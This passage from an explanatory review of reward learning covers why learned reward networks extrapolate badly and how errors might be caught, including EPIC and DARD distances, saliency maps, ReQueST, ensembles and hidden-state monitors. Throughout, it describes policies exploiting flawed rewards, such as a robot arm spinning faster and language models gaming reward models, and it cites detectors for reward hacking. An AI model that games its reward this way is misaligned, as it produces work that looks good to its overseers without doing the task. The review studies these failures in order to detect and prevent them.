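Eight of Reacher's thirteen inputs (the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the joint speeds) don't directly affect the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed all eight, the policy improved drastically. When they removed only some, performance fell almost in proportion to the number that remained. Each irrelevant input is one more variable that the network can wrongly tie to reward, and training corrects that mistake only if the comparisons happen to contradict it.

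Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, because the worst error involved the spoon's position, which the reward does depend on. The researchers also estimated the KL divergence, summed over both directions, between the states in the reward network's training data and those the policy visited. Removing the irrelevant inputs reduced this divergence from 18.7 to 8.6 in Itch Scratching but raised it from 4.7 to 7.0 in Feeding.

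An irrelevant input harms extrapolation most when it is perfectly correlated with the relevant one in the training data. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) set up this case with a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. The test comparisons swapped the colours. The table shows how often the reward network scored the correct trajectory higher.

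| Task | Numerical inputs, same colours | Numerical inputs, swapped | Camera images, same colours | Camera images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 99% | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 100% | 83% | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 87% | 100% | 5% |

An accuracy far below 50% means the network was mostly following colour. Camera images made the problem worse in every task, probably because colour is easier to extract from pixels than relative size. But the results for numerical inputs vary widely, even though colour was equally misleading in all four tasks. A perfect correlation in the data therefore makes this failure possible but not certain.

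Language models pick up similar shortcuts. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a task of choosing the odd one out among five foods, four of which belong to the same category. Reward models trained on one category, such as fruit, often did no better than guessing on the others, probably because they had learned to reward anything outside that category. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports that reward models that judge text about images often learned to rely on the text alone and failed when its wording changed slightly.

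Developers cannot delete length from a text as they can delete joint speed from a robot's inputs, so they have instead chosen training data that do not favour long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) report in *One Bias After Another* that this can overcorrect. They had a language model make correct solutions to school mathematics problems wordier, raising the average length from 171 words to 477. Several recent reward models then chose the correct solution over a short wrong one less often than before, while an older model had the opposite bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated cues of this kind, so correcting one can redirect the policy toward another.

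### More data, and data with exceptions

In Tien and colleagues' experiments, more comparisons helped on some tasks but not others. Going from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding but left it near zero in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, the success rate rose from 4% to 10% and held-out accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

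*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) suggests one reason for the difference, based on six small grid-world tasks with misleading cues. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. Agents in the recordings often stop at the goal, so a reward network may learn to reward calm water. The policy can then earn reward by standing still anywhere. In the other three tasks, the cue was the goal's usual position or colour, which was right 90% of the time in training. Low-return recordings made up at most 10% of the data, to imitate real datasets in which failures are rare.

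The standard method often learned the right reward, but in some runs it learned the wrong one. In a task with lava to avoid, its return averaged 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The proposed method sorted recordings into a single order, choosing which to rank next by how much their ranking would reduce uncertainty about the network's weights. It averaged 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. In a separate test with 25 runs of each method, the standard method failed 6 times and the proposed method failed twice. That difference is suggestive but could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

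When Chen and colleagues gave the standard method 900 comparisons, some runs still failed. With 1,500, its results were about as steady as those of their own method with 300 queries. However, Hwang and colleagues found that increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped ordinary reward networks. The results probably differ because the grid-world recordings contained exceptions, such as agents that stopped away from the goal, and a larger sample contains more of them. In the cube tasks, the larger cube never had the other colour, so no number of comparisons could reveal the mistake.

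Two other results from the cube tasks support this explanation. Training one network on all four tasks, with the larger cube red in two and blue in the other two, improved results on Pick with swapped colours from 54% to 71%, and from 17% to 53% with camera images. People can also state the reason for a choice, such as that the cube is larger. Hwang and colleagues converted each reason into a direction in the network's internal representation and trained the network to explain the choice by differences along that direction. With this method, Pick reached 82% in the two-task version with numerical inputs. Doubling the comparisons to 2,000 per task raised this to 91%, so more data helped once the labels indicated which feature mattered.

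New data from the policy should also supply exceptions, and it did for Christiano and colleagues, but it did not solve the problem when Tien and colleagues tried it. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, labeled all the new pairs, and continued training both networks. The reward network remained accurate on test pairs, but the policy still performed poorly. They call the test preliminary, so it is weak evidence against collecting comparisons during training.

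They also tried to keep the policy near the original data by subtracting a penalty from the reward, proportional to a classifier's estimate of how unlike the data each state was. The penalty did not improve the results at any strength and sometimes made them worse. The classifier was also a frozen network, so the policy could exploit its errors as well as the reward network's.

### Mistakes in the labels

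People do not always choose the better of two clips. Tien and colleagues imitated four kinds of imperfect judge:

- One chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so close calls often went the wrong way.
- One gave more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning.
- One skipped pairs in which both clips were bad.
- One gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

The policies got much worse, although accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. For the first and third judges, it was at least as high as with perfect labels. The first judge mislabeled fewer than 3% of the pairs, yet more comparisons from it appeared to make the policy worse, and irrelevant inputs worsened it further. This happened even though the judge's mistakes are exactly the kind that the training formula assumes, which might be expected to average out with more data.

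The researchers compared learned and true rewards with the EPIC distance, which is 0 when two rewards are equivalent for training a policy and grows as they differ more. The distance depends on the states used to compute it. On the training states in Feeding, the network trained on the first judge's labels was closer to the true reward than the network trained on perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On states that policies visited during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). These differences are small and come from three runs, so the fall in policy performance is better evidence than the distances.

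Label noise has not been shown to have the same effect in language models. When Aouad and colleagues added noise, they found nothing like the robots' collapse, and their square-root relation between true reward and the amount of data still fitted well. The noise may still have lowered the true reward, since a curve can keep its shape while the rewards along it fall.

### Missing and complicated causes

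A reward network cannot score something it has no information about. In one version of Feeding, Tien and colleagues hid some of the inputs that the true reward depends on, including the food's location. The policy trained on the resulting reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the network had all the inputs. The 97% is far above the 60% in the main experiment, so results in this task evidently depend a lot on the details of the setup.

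The policy did not need the missing inputs. When trained on the true reward without them, it succeeded 99% of the time, because a robot can learn from a reward for eating to hold the spoon level even if it cannot observe the food. So developers may have to give the reward network more information than the policy needs. Without those inputs, the learned reward was far from the true one even on the training states (an EPIC distance of 0.68, compared with 0.17 with them), which means extrapolation does not fully explain the failure. The policy trained on that reward also moved much further from the data.

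In Itch Scratching, the network's inputs contained the information it needed, but not in a form it could easily use. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact, and does not press too hard. The network could in principle have worked this out from the positions and forces at the current and previous steps, but it failed to do so even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a single hand-made input indicating whether the robot had just scratched.

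Tien and colleagues suspect that the network learns simple trends in a few inputs that hold throughout a trajectory, and so never learns a rule in which each input matters only in combination with others. The measured slopes are consistent with this, because they stayed nearly constant over time. The remedy requires someone to know what a scratch is and write code to detect it, which is part of the work that learning a reward was supposed to avoid.

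### Larger networks

The evidence on network size is more conflicting than that on any other factor. Tien and colleagues found that larger networks helped steadily only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the same amount of data, performance first rose with size, then fell below that of the smallest network. With 780 comparisons, larger networks did worse. In one test, a network with three layers of 256 units was closer to the true reward than the standard network on the training states (distances of 0.210 and 0.233) but further from it on the states visited during policy training (0.707 and 0.598).

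Gao and colleagues, however, found that larger language reward models reduced overoptimization. Fein and colleagues tested two reward models trained the same way from Qwen base models of different sizes. They took questions that each model scored correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The model with 0.6 billion parameters switched to the user's answer 43% of the time, and the one with 8 billion switched 24% of the time. The larger model's preference for confident wording also matched the answer's correctness somewhat better. The two models hardly differed in their sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models.

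Factors other than size mattered even there. An 8-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model trained with the same procedure followed wrong suggestions 31% of the time, while another developer's model of that size did so 58% of the time. All five models tested also scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one.

*SoliReward* (2025) reports that reward models for generated videos improved greatly from 1 to 8 billion parameters but little from 8 to 14 billion. On unfamiliar videos, the gap between the scores of good and bad examples shrank at the largest size. The paper suggests that the 14-billion-parameter model had too little data and overfitted. A model can also use more computation by reasoning before it gives a score, but the survey by Wang and colleagues concludes that an evaluator that reasons better is not necessarily more robust to overoptimization.

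Two differences between the studies, the amount of comparison data and the use of pretraining, may explain much of the conflict. Extra capacity seems to help when there are enough comparisons to determine how the network uses it, and to hurt otherwise. The robot networks started from random weights, whereas a larger language model has both more capacity and better features from pretraining, its earlier training on large amounts of text. Comparing language models by size therefore tests capacity and pretrained knowledge together, and none of these studies separates their effects.

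### Two ways to read a score from a language model

Even with the same language model and the same comparisons, the way a developer extracts the score makes a difference. The usual reward model adds an output head, a layer of weights *u* that turns the model's internal representation *h* of a prompt and response into a number:

$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y).$$

The other method uses the probabilities that the model gives to the response's tokens, compared with those of a reference model, usually the same model before training:

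$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

This second kind is called an *implicit* reward. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, explain why it is more sensitive to wording. They first assume that the representations *h* stay fixed. With a separate head, one training step on a preferred response *y*<sup>+</sup> and a rejected response *y*<sup>−</sup> changes the score of another response *y*′ to the same prompt in proportion to

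$$h(x,y') \cdot \big(h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\big).$$

When only the head changes, this is the inner product from the discussion of shared weights. If pretraining gives two phrases with the same meaning similar representations, training on one also moves the other's score in the right direction.

With the implicit reward, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. Suppose all responses are one token long, and the training data contain one comparison, in which "Yes" is preferred to "No". The update changes only the weights for those two tokens. "Sure" and "Never" are not in the comparison, so the difference between their scores stays at zero however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove that in this simplified case an implicit reward model has an accuracy of exactly 50% on unseen tokens, while a model with a separate head can rank them correctly if the representations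 are suitable. In longer responses, training can even lower the score of a phrase that means the same as the preferred one, because raising the probability of one phrase leaves less for the other at the same position.

Researchers trained four small language models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement, using four wordings of agreement and four of disagreement. Reward models with a separate head and implicit reward models both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the models with a separate head were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

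The difference was smaller on realistic data. The next table gives average accuracies for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Separate head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97% | 97% |
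| Mathematics | Other mathematics data | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

Models with a separate head did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. The two kinds did about equally well on familiar mathematics, where both were nearly perfect, and when models trained on mathematics judged chat and code, where both were close to guessing. When models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, the other kind did better. Razin and colleagues leave open the cause of this reversal, so their explanation covers changes of wording but not of subject.

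They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. The task was to recognize routes through a network that visit every point once, which are easier to check than to find. The implicit reward model reached 99.3% accuracy, slightly more than the reward model with a separate head, even though it could not produce a single correct route.

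A reward model with a separate head can still be sensitive to wording. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which replacing some words with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%.

### Features from pretraining

If the score depends on representations from pretraining, reward models built on different base models could extrapolate differently even when trained on identical comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that they do in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They asked ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models based on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", relatively high, while models based on Meta's Llama favored words about achievement and freedom.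 The base models' word probabilities differed in the same way before any reward training.

The researchers then trained reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Substantially reducing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then a similar gap remained between Qwen and the other two. Another developer's reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Those models kept the original text-generating head and were trained with an extra term to preserve the pretrained features. This may have preserved the biases too, but no experiment has isolated that cause.

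One-word answers are presumably rare in preference data, so this tests extrapolation. Because such questions have no true reward, the results show that the comparisons did not determine the scores, not that either model was wrong. Christian and colleagues also found that the difference between the base models grew with their size, so larger models may not agree more on scores that the data do not determine.

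*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) suggests instead that the base model matters less. It measured how preferences change when a short prefix is added to the text. The base models started with different patterns, but these became similar after reward training, which the paper attributes mainly to the training process. Perhaps less of the base model's influence remains because the training comparisons bear more directly on ordinary responses with a prefix than on one-word answers.

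### The factors compared

| Factor | Effect on extrapolation | Setting | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant inputs that correlate with the reward | Usually worse, though removing them did not help in Feeding | Simulated robots, grid worlds, language models | Strong: several independent studies |
| Camera images in place of numerical inputs | Worse when colour is misleading | Four tasks with a simulated arm | Moderate: consistent, but one study |
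| More comparisons of the same kind | Little help without exceptions to the misleading pattern | Simulated robots, grid worlds | Moderate: the role of exceptions is partly inferred |
| Mistakes in the labels | Much worse policies for robots, no similar collapse in language models | Simulated robots, language models | Moderate for robots, weak for language models |
| Missing relevant inputs | Much worse, including on familiar states | Feeding | Moderate: large effect, one task |
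| Relevant inputs that matter only in combination | Much worse until a hand-made input replaces them | Itch Scratching | Moderate: large effect, one task |
| Larger networks | Better in several language-model tests, mixed for robots and video | Robots, language and video models | Conflicting: size, data and pretraining vary together |
| Implicit reward in place of a separate head | Worse when wording changes, equal or better when the subject changes | Language models up to 8 billion parameters | Strong for wording, unexplained for subject |
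| Choice of pretrained model | Different scores from identical comparisons | Language models | Moderate for one-word answers, conflicting for other biases |

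## Can the errors be detected before a policy exploits them?

Researchers usually test a reward network on comparisons held out from training. These come from the same source as the training data, so they mostly test the network on inputs like those it was trained on. If one held-out comparison in 10,000 includes a very fast robot arm, a network that gets every such comparison wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. This is how the networks of Tien and colleagues could rank held-out pairs accurately and still produce policies that failed, and how the top reward model on a benchmark could score gibberish above GPT-5's answers.

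Another common test is to train a policy on the learned reward and observe its behavior. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that a policy may behave badly because the reinforcement learning failed, and can behave well even when the learned reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the network ranks them A, C, B. The policy goes to A, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst of the three states.

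### Measuring the distance to the true reward

Rewards with very different numbers can favour the same policies. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are favoured, and neither does *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each move from *s* to *s*′, where Φ gives every state a number. Over a long trajectory these additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state. Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed the EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance, which Tien and colleagues used to compare learned and true rewards directly.

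The first step of EPIC removes any shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where *S*, *S*′ and *A* are states and an action drawn independently at random. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions (moves from one state to the next). The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which reaches its maximum of 1 when the two rewards are exactly opposed.

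The result can depend on which transitions are chosen. In the earlier example, the true reward is −|*x*| and the network learned *x*. If the reward depends only on the state a move leads to, the first step just subtracts an average, so only the correlation matters.

| States compared | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0, 1, 2 | −1 | 1 |

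Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show the same problem in a maze. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random actions, 0.00005 on an expert's transitions and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. A reward network trained on comparisons had distances of 0.069, 0.100 and 0.057 on the same three sets. The policy trained on Mirage had a true return of −30.4, against −5.6 for the policy trained on the network, so only the distances on the mixture ranked the two rewards correctly.

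EPIC detected rewards that failed outside their training data when it was computed on suitable transitions. On transitions from random actions, two networks trained with the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues had EPIC distances of 0.57 and 0.78 from the true reward. The policies trained alongside these networks had true returns of about −5, but new policies trained on the finished rewards had true returns of −27 and −31.

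Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance caps how much return a policy can lose, if the comparison covers every transition the relevant policies make. This condition is hard to check before the policy exists. The guarantee is also limited, because *STARC* (2023) proves that no EPIC-like distance is *sound*, meaning a small distance doesn't cap the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst achievable returns.

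Another problem is that EPIC pairs states at random, so the network has to score impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) found that this can reverse the ranking of two networks. In its version of Reacher, a policy trained on one network had a return of 82.3, almost the same as a policy trained on the true reward, while a policy trained on another network had 32.8. Yet EPIC put the better network further from the true reward, at a distance of 0.182, compared with 0.165 for the worse one.

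Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), changes the first step to

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where a model of the environment supplies *S*′ as a state that can follow *s*, and *S*″ as one that can follow *s*′. DARD gave distances of 0.050 and 0.064, in the right order. It needs an accurate model of the environment, and it works poorly where neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, because noise in the network then dominates the comparison.

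DARD also stays close to the chosen transitions by design, so it doesn't penalize errors that no policy can reach. But if those transitions come from the training data, it will miss errors that a policy could reach later.

### Inspecting what the network responds to

EPIC and DARD require the true reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tried to find errors by inspecting the network instead. They used *saliency maps*, which show how strongly the output depends on each part of the input. For Atari games, they blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. They then made artificial inputs to test the explanations the maps suggested.

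In one task, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block on a small grid, and the reward network received images of the grid before and after each move. The saliency map showed that the first image had little effect on the network's output. The researchers guessed that the network was giving reward whenever the second image contained no visible goal block, since an agent that reaches the block covers it. Tests with artificial images supported this guess. The output was close to 1 when they deleted the block, even though the agent had not reached a goal, and close to 0 when they added a second block and placed the agent on the first.

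Such a rule matches the true reward on all normal play, so testing on held-out data would not reveal it. However, on a new grid with two goals, a policy trained on this reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still raised the output from slightly below zero to about zero. The researchers note that the rule would fail badly if the agent could make the goal blocks disappear some other way.

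In the game Seaquest, saliency maps showed that a learned reward network responded mainly to the on-screen score. Hiding the score made the network's outputs much noisier, yet a policy trained on those outputs still earned 540 points, against 934 with the true reward. Saliency maps can therefore reveal a shortcut without showing whether it affects the policy. The size of a change in the outputs is also a poor guide to its effect on the policy. Multiplying every reward by a large positive constant changes all the outputs but not the optimal policy, while swapping the rewards of the two best states may change the outputs very little and the policy a lot. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) addresses part of this problem by converting the learned reward into a simpler, equivalent one before it is inspected.

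### Showing people what scores highly

A more direct approach is to search for behaviour that the network scores highly and ask people whether it is good. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, did this with a method called ReQueST. It first trains a model of the environment on recorded behaviour, then invents trajectories τ by solving

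$$\max_\tau \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where *p*(τ) is the model's probability for the trajectory and λ controls how realistic it must be. There are four choices of *J*: the predicted reward, the predicted reward with its sign reversed, the disagreement among several reward networks, and the distance from trajectories that already have labels. A person labels the results, the networks train on the labels, and the cycle repeats.

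The method exposed an extrapolation error in a simple navigation task. The demonstrations went up and to the right to a goal, and the network also predicted high reward for going further in that direction. The first trajectories with the highest predicted reward therefore ended in the upper right corner, well past the goal. Once the user labeled them as neutral, the error disappeared.

The finished network recognized every unsafe state in the test data, and the agent using it never entered a trap near that corner. Agents whose reward networks were trained only on states visited in the training environment failed 75% of the time.

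This task suited the method because a program with access to the true reward stood in for the user, and the search could place the agent anywhere on the map. Omitting the trajectories chosen for disagreement hurt the final result, but omitting the reward-maximizing ones did not, presumably because the other kinds covered the same places. In a car-racing game, trajectories that ignored the environment model were hard to interpret, and the method worked best when every trajectory was physically possible according to the model. A search may therefore have to exclude some unfamiliar inputs so that people can judge the ones it shows them.

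*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) repeated the approach with paid workers. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Workers spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the environment model. One worker then spent about 10 hours rating 500 random clips and 200 that the researchers had optimized for very high or very low predicted reward.

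The agent ate two apples on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning collected all three. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, even counting the workers' own falls. Rahtz and colleagues note that the method assumes people can recognize unsafe states.

For language models, the adversarial attacks described earlier can also help detect errors, since people can read the high-scoring responses that an attack finds. But an attack that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. The gradient attack of Tiwari and colleagues failed on a process reward model that an ordinary policy then exploited completely.

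### Comparing several reward networks

If several networks fit the same data but disagree about a new input, at least some of them must be wrong there. In the one-dimensional example, training never changes the weight *a*, so five networks that start with *a* at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 keep those values. They agree perfectly on the data, but at *x* = 3 their outputs range from −3 to +3. Taking the lowest output would give the true reward, −3.

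The test fails if the networks extrapolate in the same way. If all five continue the trend in the data, they make the same error and the test detects no disagreement.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured both effects in language models. They pretrained a model five times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. From each pretrained model they trained five reward models, varying only the seed for the reward training. This gave 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes, up to 3 billion parameters.

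The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, for both the summaries and an assistant's replies. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more, even about responses that those from other runs scored much lower. Training a policy on one reward model increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

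Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five reward models into an *ensemble* and used its average score to choose summaries. A larger reward model, standing in for the true reward, preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting policy in these shares of cases:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble, different seeds for reward training only | 87.3% |
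| Ensemble, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also did best in reinforcement learning, where the stand-in reward fell during optimization only with the smallest reward models. However, the stand-in probably shared some of the ensemble's errors. Both were trained on the same comparisons, and more overoptimization appeared when the same policies were evaluated with a separate language model that had not been trained on those comparisons.

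Even the more varied ensembles missed some large errors. About 8% of the assistant replies in the training comparisons contained lists, but roughly half of the policy's replies did after it was trained on the ensemble. The Reddit summaries doubled in length. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. All the reward models in each ensemble rewarded these changes.

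Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the data, where all members may extrapolate the same way. Disagreement between members can reveal errors that depend on a network's random start or pretraining. It is much less likely to reveal errors caused by a misleading correlation in the comparisons, because every member learns from those comparisons. For example, five networks trained on the Reacher data would probably all reward joint speed.

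Using different base models might help further, since reward models built on Gemma and Llama scored one-word answers differently after identical training. But that would not remove a misleading correlation from the comparisons either.

### Signals in hidden states

Researchers have recently looked for warnings in *hidden states*, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that a policy's hidden states contain information about response quality. Two responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels, and this difference grew in deeper layers. Responses with more similar hidden states also tended to get closer scores from the reward model.

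R2M feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model and updates a small part of the reward model throughout policy training. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. Adding the hidden states without further training lowered accuracy to 68% or 69%.

The trained policies also improved, but the method is designed to correct the reward model, not to detect its errors. The updates use the model's own highest and lowest scores as labels, so they could reinforce its confident errors. The accuracy figures again come from held-out data, so they don't measure how well the reward model extrapolates.

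Two other papers do try to detect exploitation. *IR3* (2026) reconstructs the reward that a trained policy seems to follow, then divides the reconstructed network's score into contributions from separate features. It finds these features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses hidden states as a small number of active features. More than 90% of the outputs it flagged as exploiting the reward did exploit it. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to a language model's hidden states while it writes. A classifier then estimates whether the response exploits the reward. The classifier learned from two versions of the model, one trained on known exploits and the other on ordinary instructions.

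Both methods examine a policy that has already learned to exploit a reward, so they can stop the behaviour from spreading but cannot check a reward network in advance. The second also depends on examples of exploitation, so it may miss a new exploit that looks different inside the model. The survey by Wang and colleagues groups detection methods into those used during training, during generation, and afterwards, with no category for methods used before policy training.

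### Which tests work without the true reward?

Saliency maps, disagreement and hidden states can all identify suspicious inputs without the true reward, but none can establish the correct score. EPIC and DARD can measure the error, but they need the true reward, or a trusted substitute, for every transition they compare, so they are useful mainly for testing reward-learning methods on benchmarks.

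The most promising test for real use is to search for behaviour that the reward network scores highly and ask people to judge it. They need to judge correctly only the inputs that the search selects. ReQueST found and corrected an extrapolation error this way before deployment. However, the evidence comes from small simulated tasks, and the test can miss errors that the search doesn't reach or that people can't recognize.

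A search may be unnecessary if the behaviour in question is already common. Luo and colleagues compared learned scores with true outcomes on the starting policy's attempts, and used the comparison to predict which robot failures would become more common. This check cannot find errors on behaviour that the starting policy never produces.

Disagreement among networks can help researchers choose which behaviour people should judge, but the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that it should not be the only criterion. People should also judge unusual, high-scoring behaviour on which all the networks agree, because an ensemble gives no warning there.

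## Do Lipschitz constraints and gradient penalties control rewards outside the data?

Limiting how fast a reward network's output can change with its input also limits how wrong the network can be close to its training data. The network can still overrate unfamiliar states, and the limit on a state's score gets looser the further the state is from the data. Such limits have helped a lot in imitation learning, but mainly with discriminators that keep training alongside the policy, which is an easier case than a frozen reward network.

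### How much the bound allows

The *Lipschitz constant* of a reward network *r* is the smallest number *L* for which

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is a training input and *x* lies at distance *d* from it, then

$$r(x_i) - Ld \;\le\; r(x) \;\le\; r(x_i) + Ld.$$

Suppose the best reward in the data is 1 and the Lipschitz constant *L* is 1. A state at distance 5 from the best training state can still score 6, unless another training state sets a lower cap. With *L* = 0.1 the cap falls to 1.5, but two training states that are 0.5 apart can differ in reward by at most 0.05. Even if people always prefer one of them, the Bradley-Terry formula can give that choice at most a 51% probability, compared with 62% when *L* = 1. A constraint tight enough to limit rewards far from the data therefore makes it harder to distinguish good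 states from bad ones within the data.

The bound also doesn't determine whether the learned reward rises or falls away from the data. If the true reward has a Lipschitz constant of *L*\* and the network is exactly right at a training state, its error at distance *d* from that state is at most (*L* + *L*\*)*d*. The earlier one-dimensional example reaches this limit at *x* = 3, which is 3 away from the data. The learned reward *x* and the true reward −|*x*| both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the limit is 6, and the two rewards there are 3 and −3.

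Tightening the constraint to *L* = 0.5 barely helps. The closest fit to the data is 0.5*x* − 0.5, which outputs 1 at *x* = 3, so the error there is still 4. The fit is now also wrong by up to 0.5 inside the data. Because the new fit ranks all states in the same order as before, a policy that maximizes it still moves right, past 0.

The spinning Reacher arm is probably a failure of this kind, because the learned reward rose only gently with joint speed. Even a limit of *L* = 0.1 allows the reward to rise by 0.1 per unit of speed, so a policy can still gain a lot by spinning much faster.

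The constraint does rule out a large change in reward over a short distance. In the earlier example of a reward with 1,000 inputs, changing each input by 0.01 in the right direction raised the score by 10. The combined input change has a length of only 0.32, so with *L* = 1 the score could rise by at most 0.32. Lipschitz constraints are therefore much better suited to stopping small adversarial changes than to stopping a policy that goes far from the data.

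*L* means little without the units of the reward and the inputs. Dividing every reward by 10 divides *L* by 10 but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians divides the slope for that input by about 57. *L* has to be judged against the differences in reward between training states, with distance measured on a scale that suits the task.

### The gradient penalty

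For a differentiable function, the Lipschitz constant is the length of the steepest gradient anywhere in its input space. A *gradient penalty* is an extra term in the training loss that discourages steep gradients at chosen points. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied it in detail for discriminators. Their loss is

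$$\ell_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \zeta}\Big[\big(\lVert \nabla_{s,a} D(s,a) \rVert - k\big)^2\Big].$$

Here ζ is the rule for choosing the points, *k* is the target slope, and λ is the strength of the penalty. A training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of expert samples and a batch of agent samples, and compute the ordinary classification loss.
2. Choose points according to ζ.
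3. At each point, compute how the discriminator's output changes with each part of the state and action, and take the length of that gradient.
4. Subtract *k*, square the result, average over the points and multiply by λ.
5. Add this to the classification loss and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

With the usual gradient penalty settings, *k* = 1 and λ = 10, a point where the discriminator has a slope of 3 adds 40 to the penalty before averaging. A discriminator that always outputs 0.5 has a classification loss of only about 1.4, so the penalty easily dominates when slopes are large.

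The formula also penalizes slopes below *k*, which a Lipschitz constraint would allow. Blondé and colleagues tried a one-sided version that penalizes only slopes above *k*, and it performed about the same. Setting *k* = 0, which penalizes any nonzero slope in the discriminator, worked poorly unless the penalty was very weak.

They compared three ways of choosing the points:

- *Between expert and agent.* Draw a line from an expert sample to an agent sample and pick a random point on it.
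- *Around expert samples.* Add random noise to an expert sample.
- *Around agent samples.* Add random noise to an agent sample.

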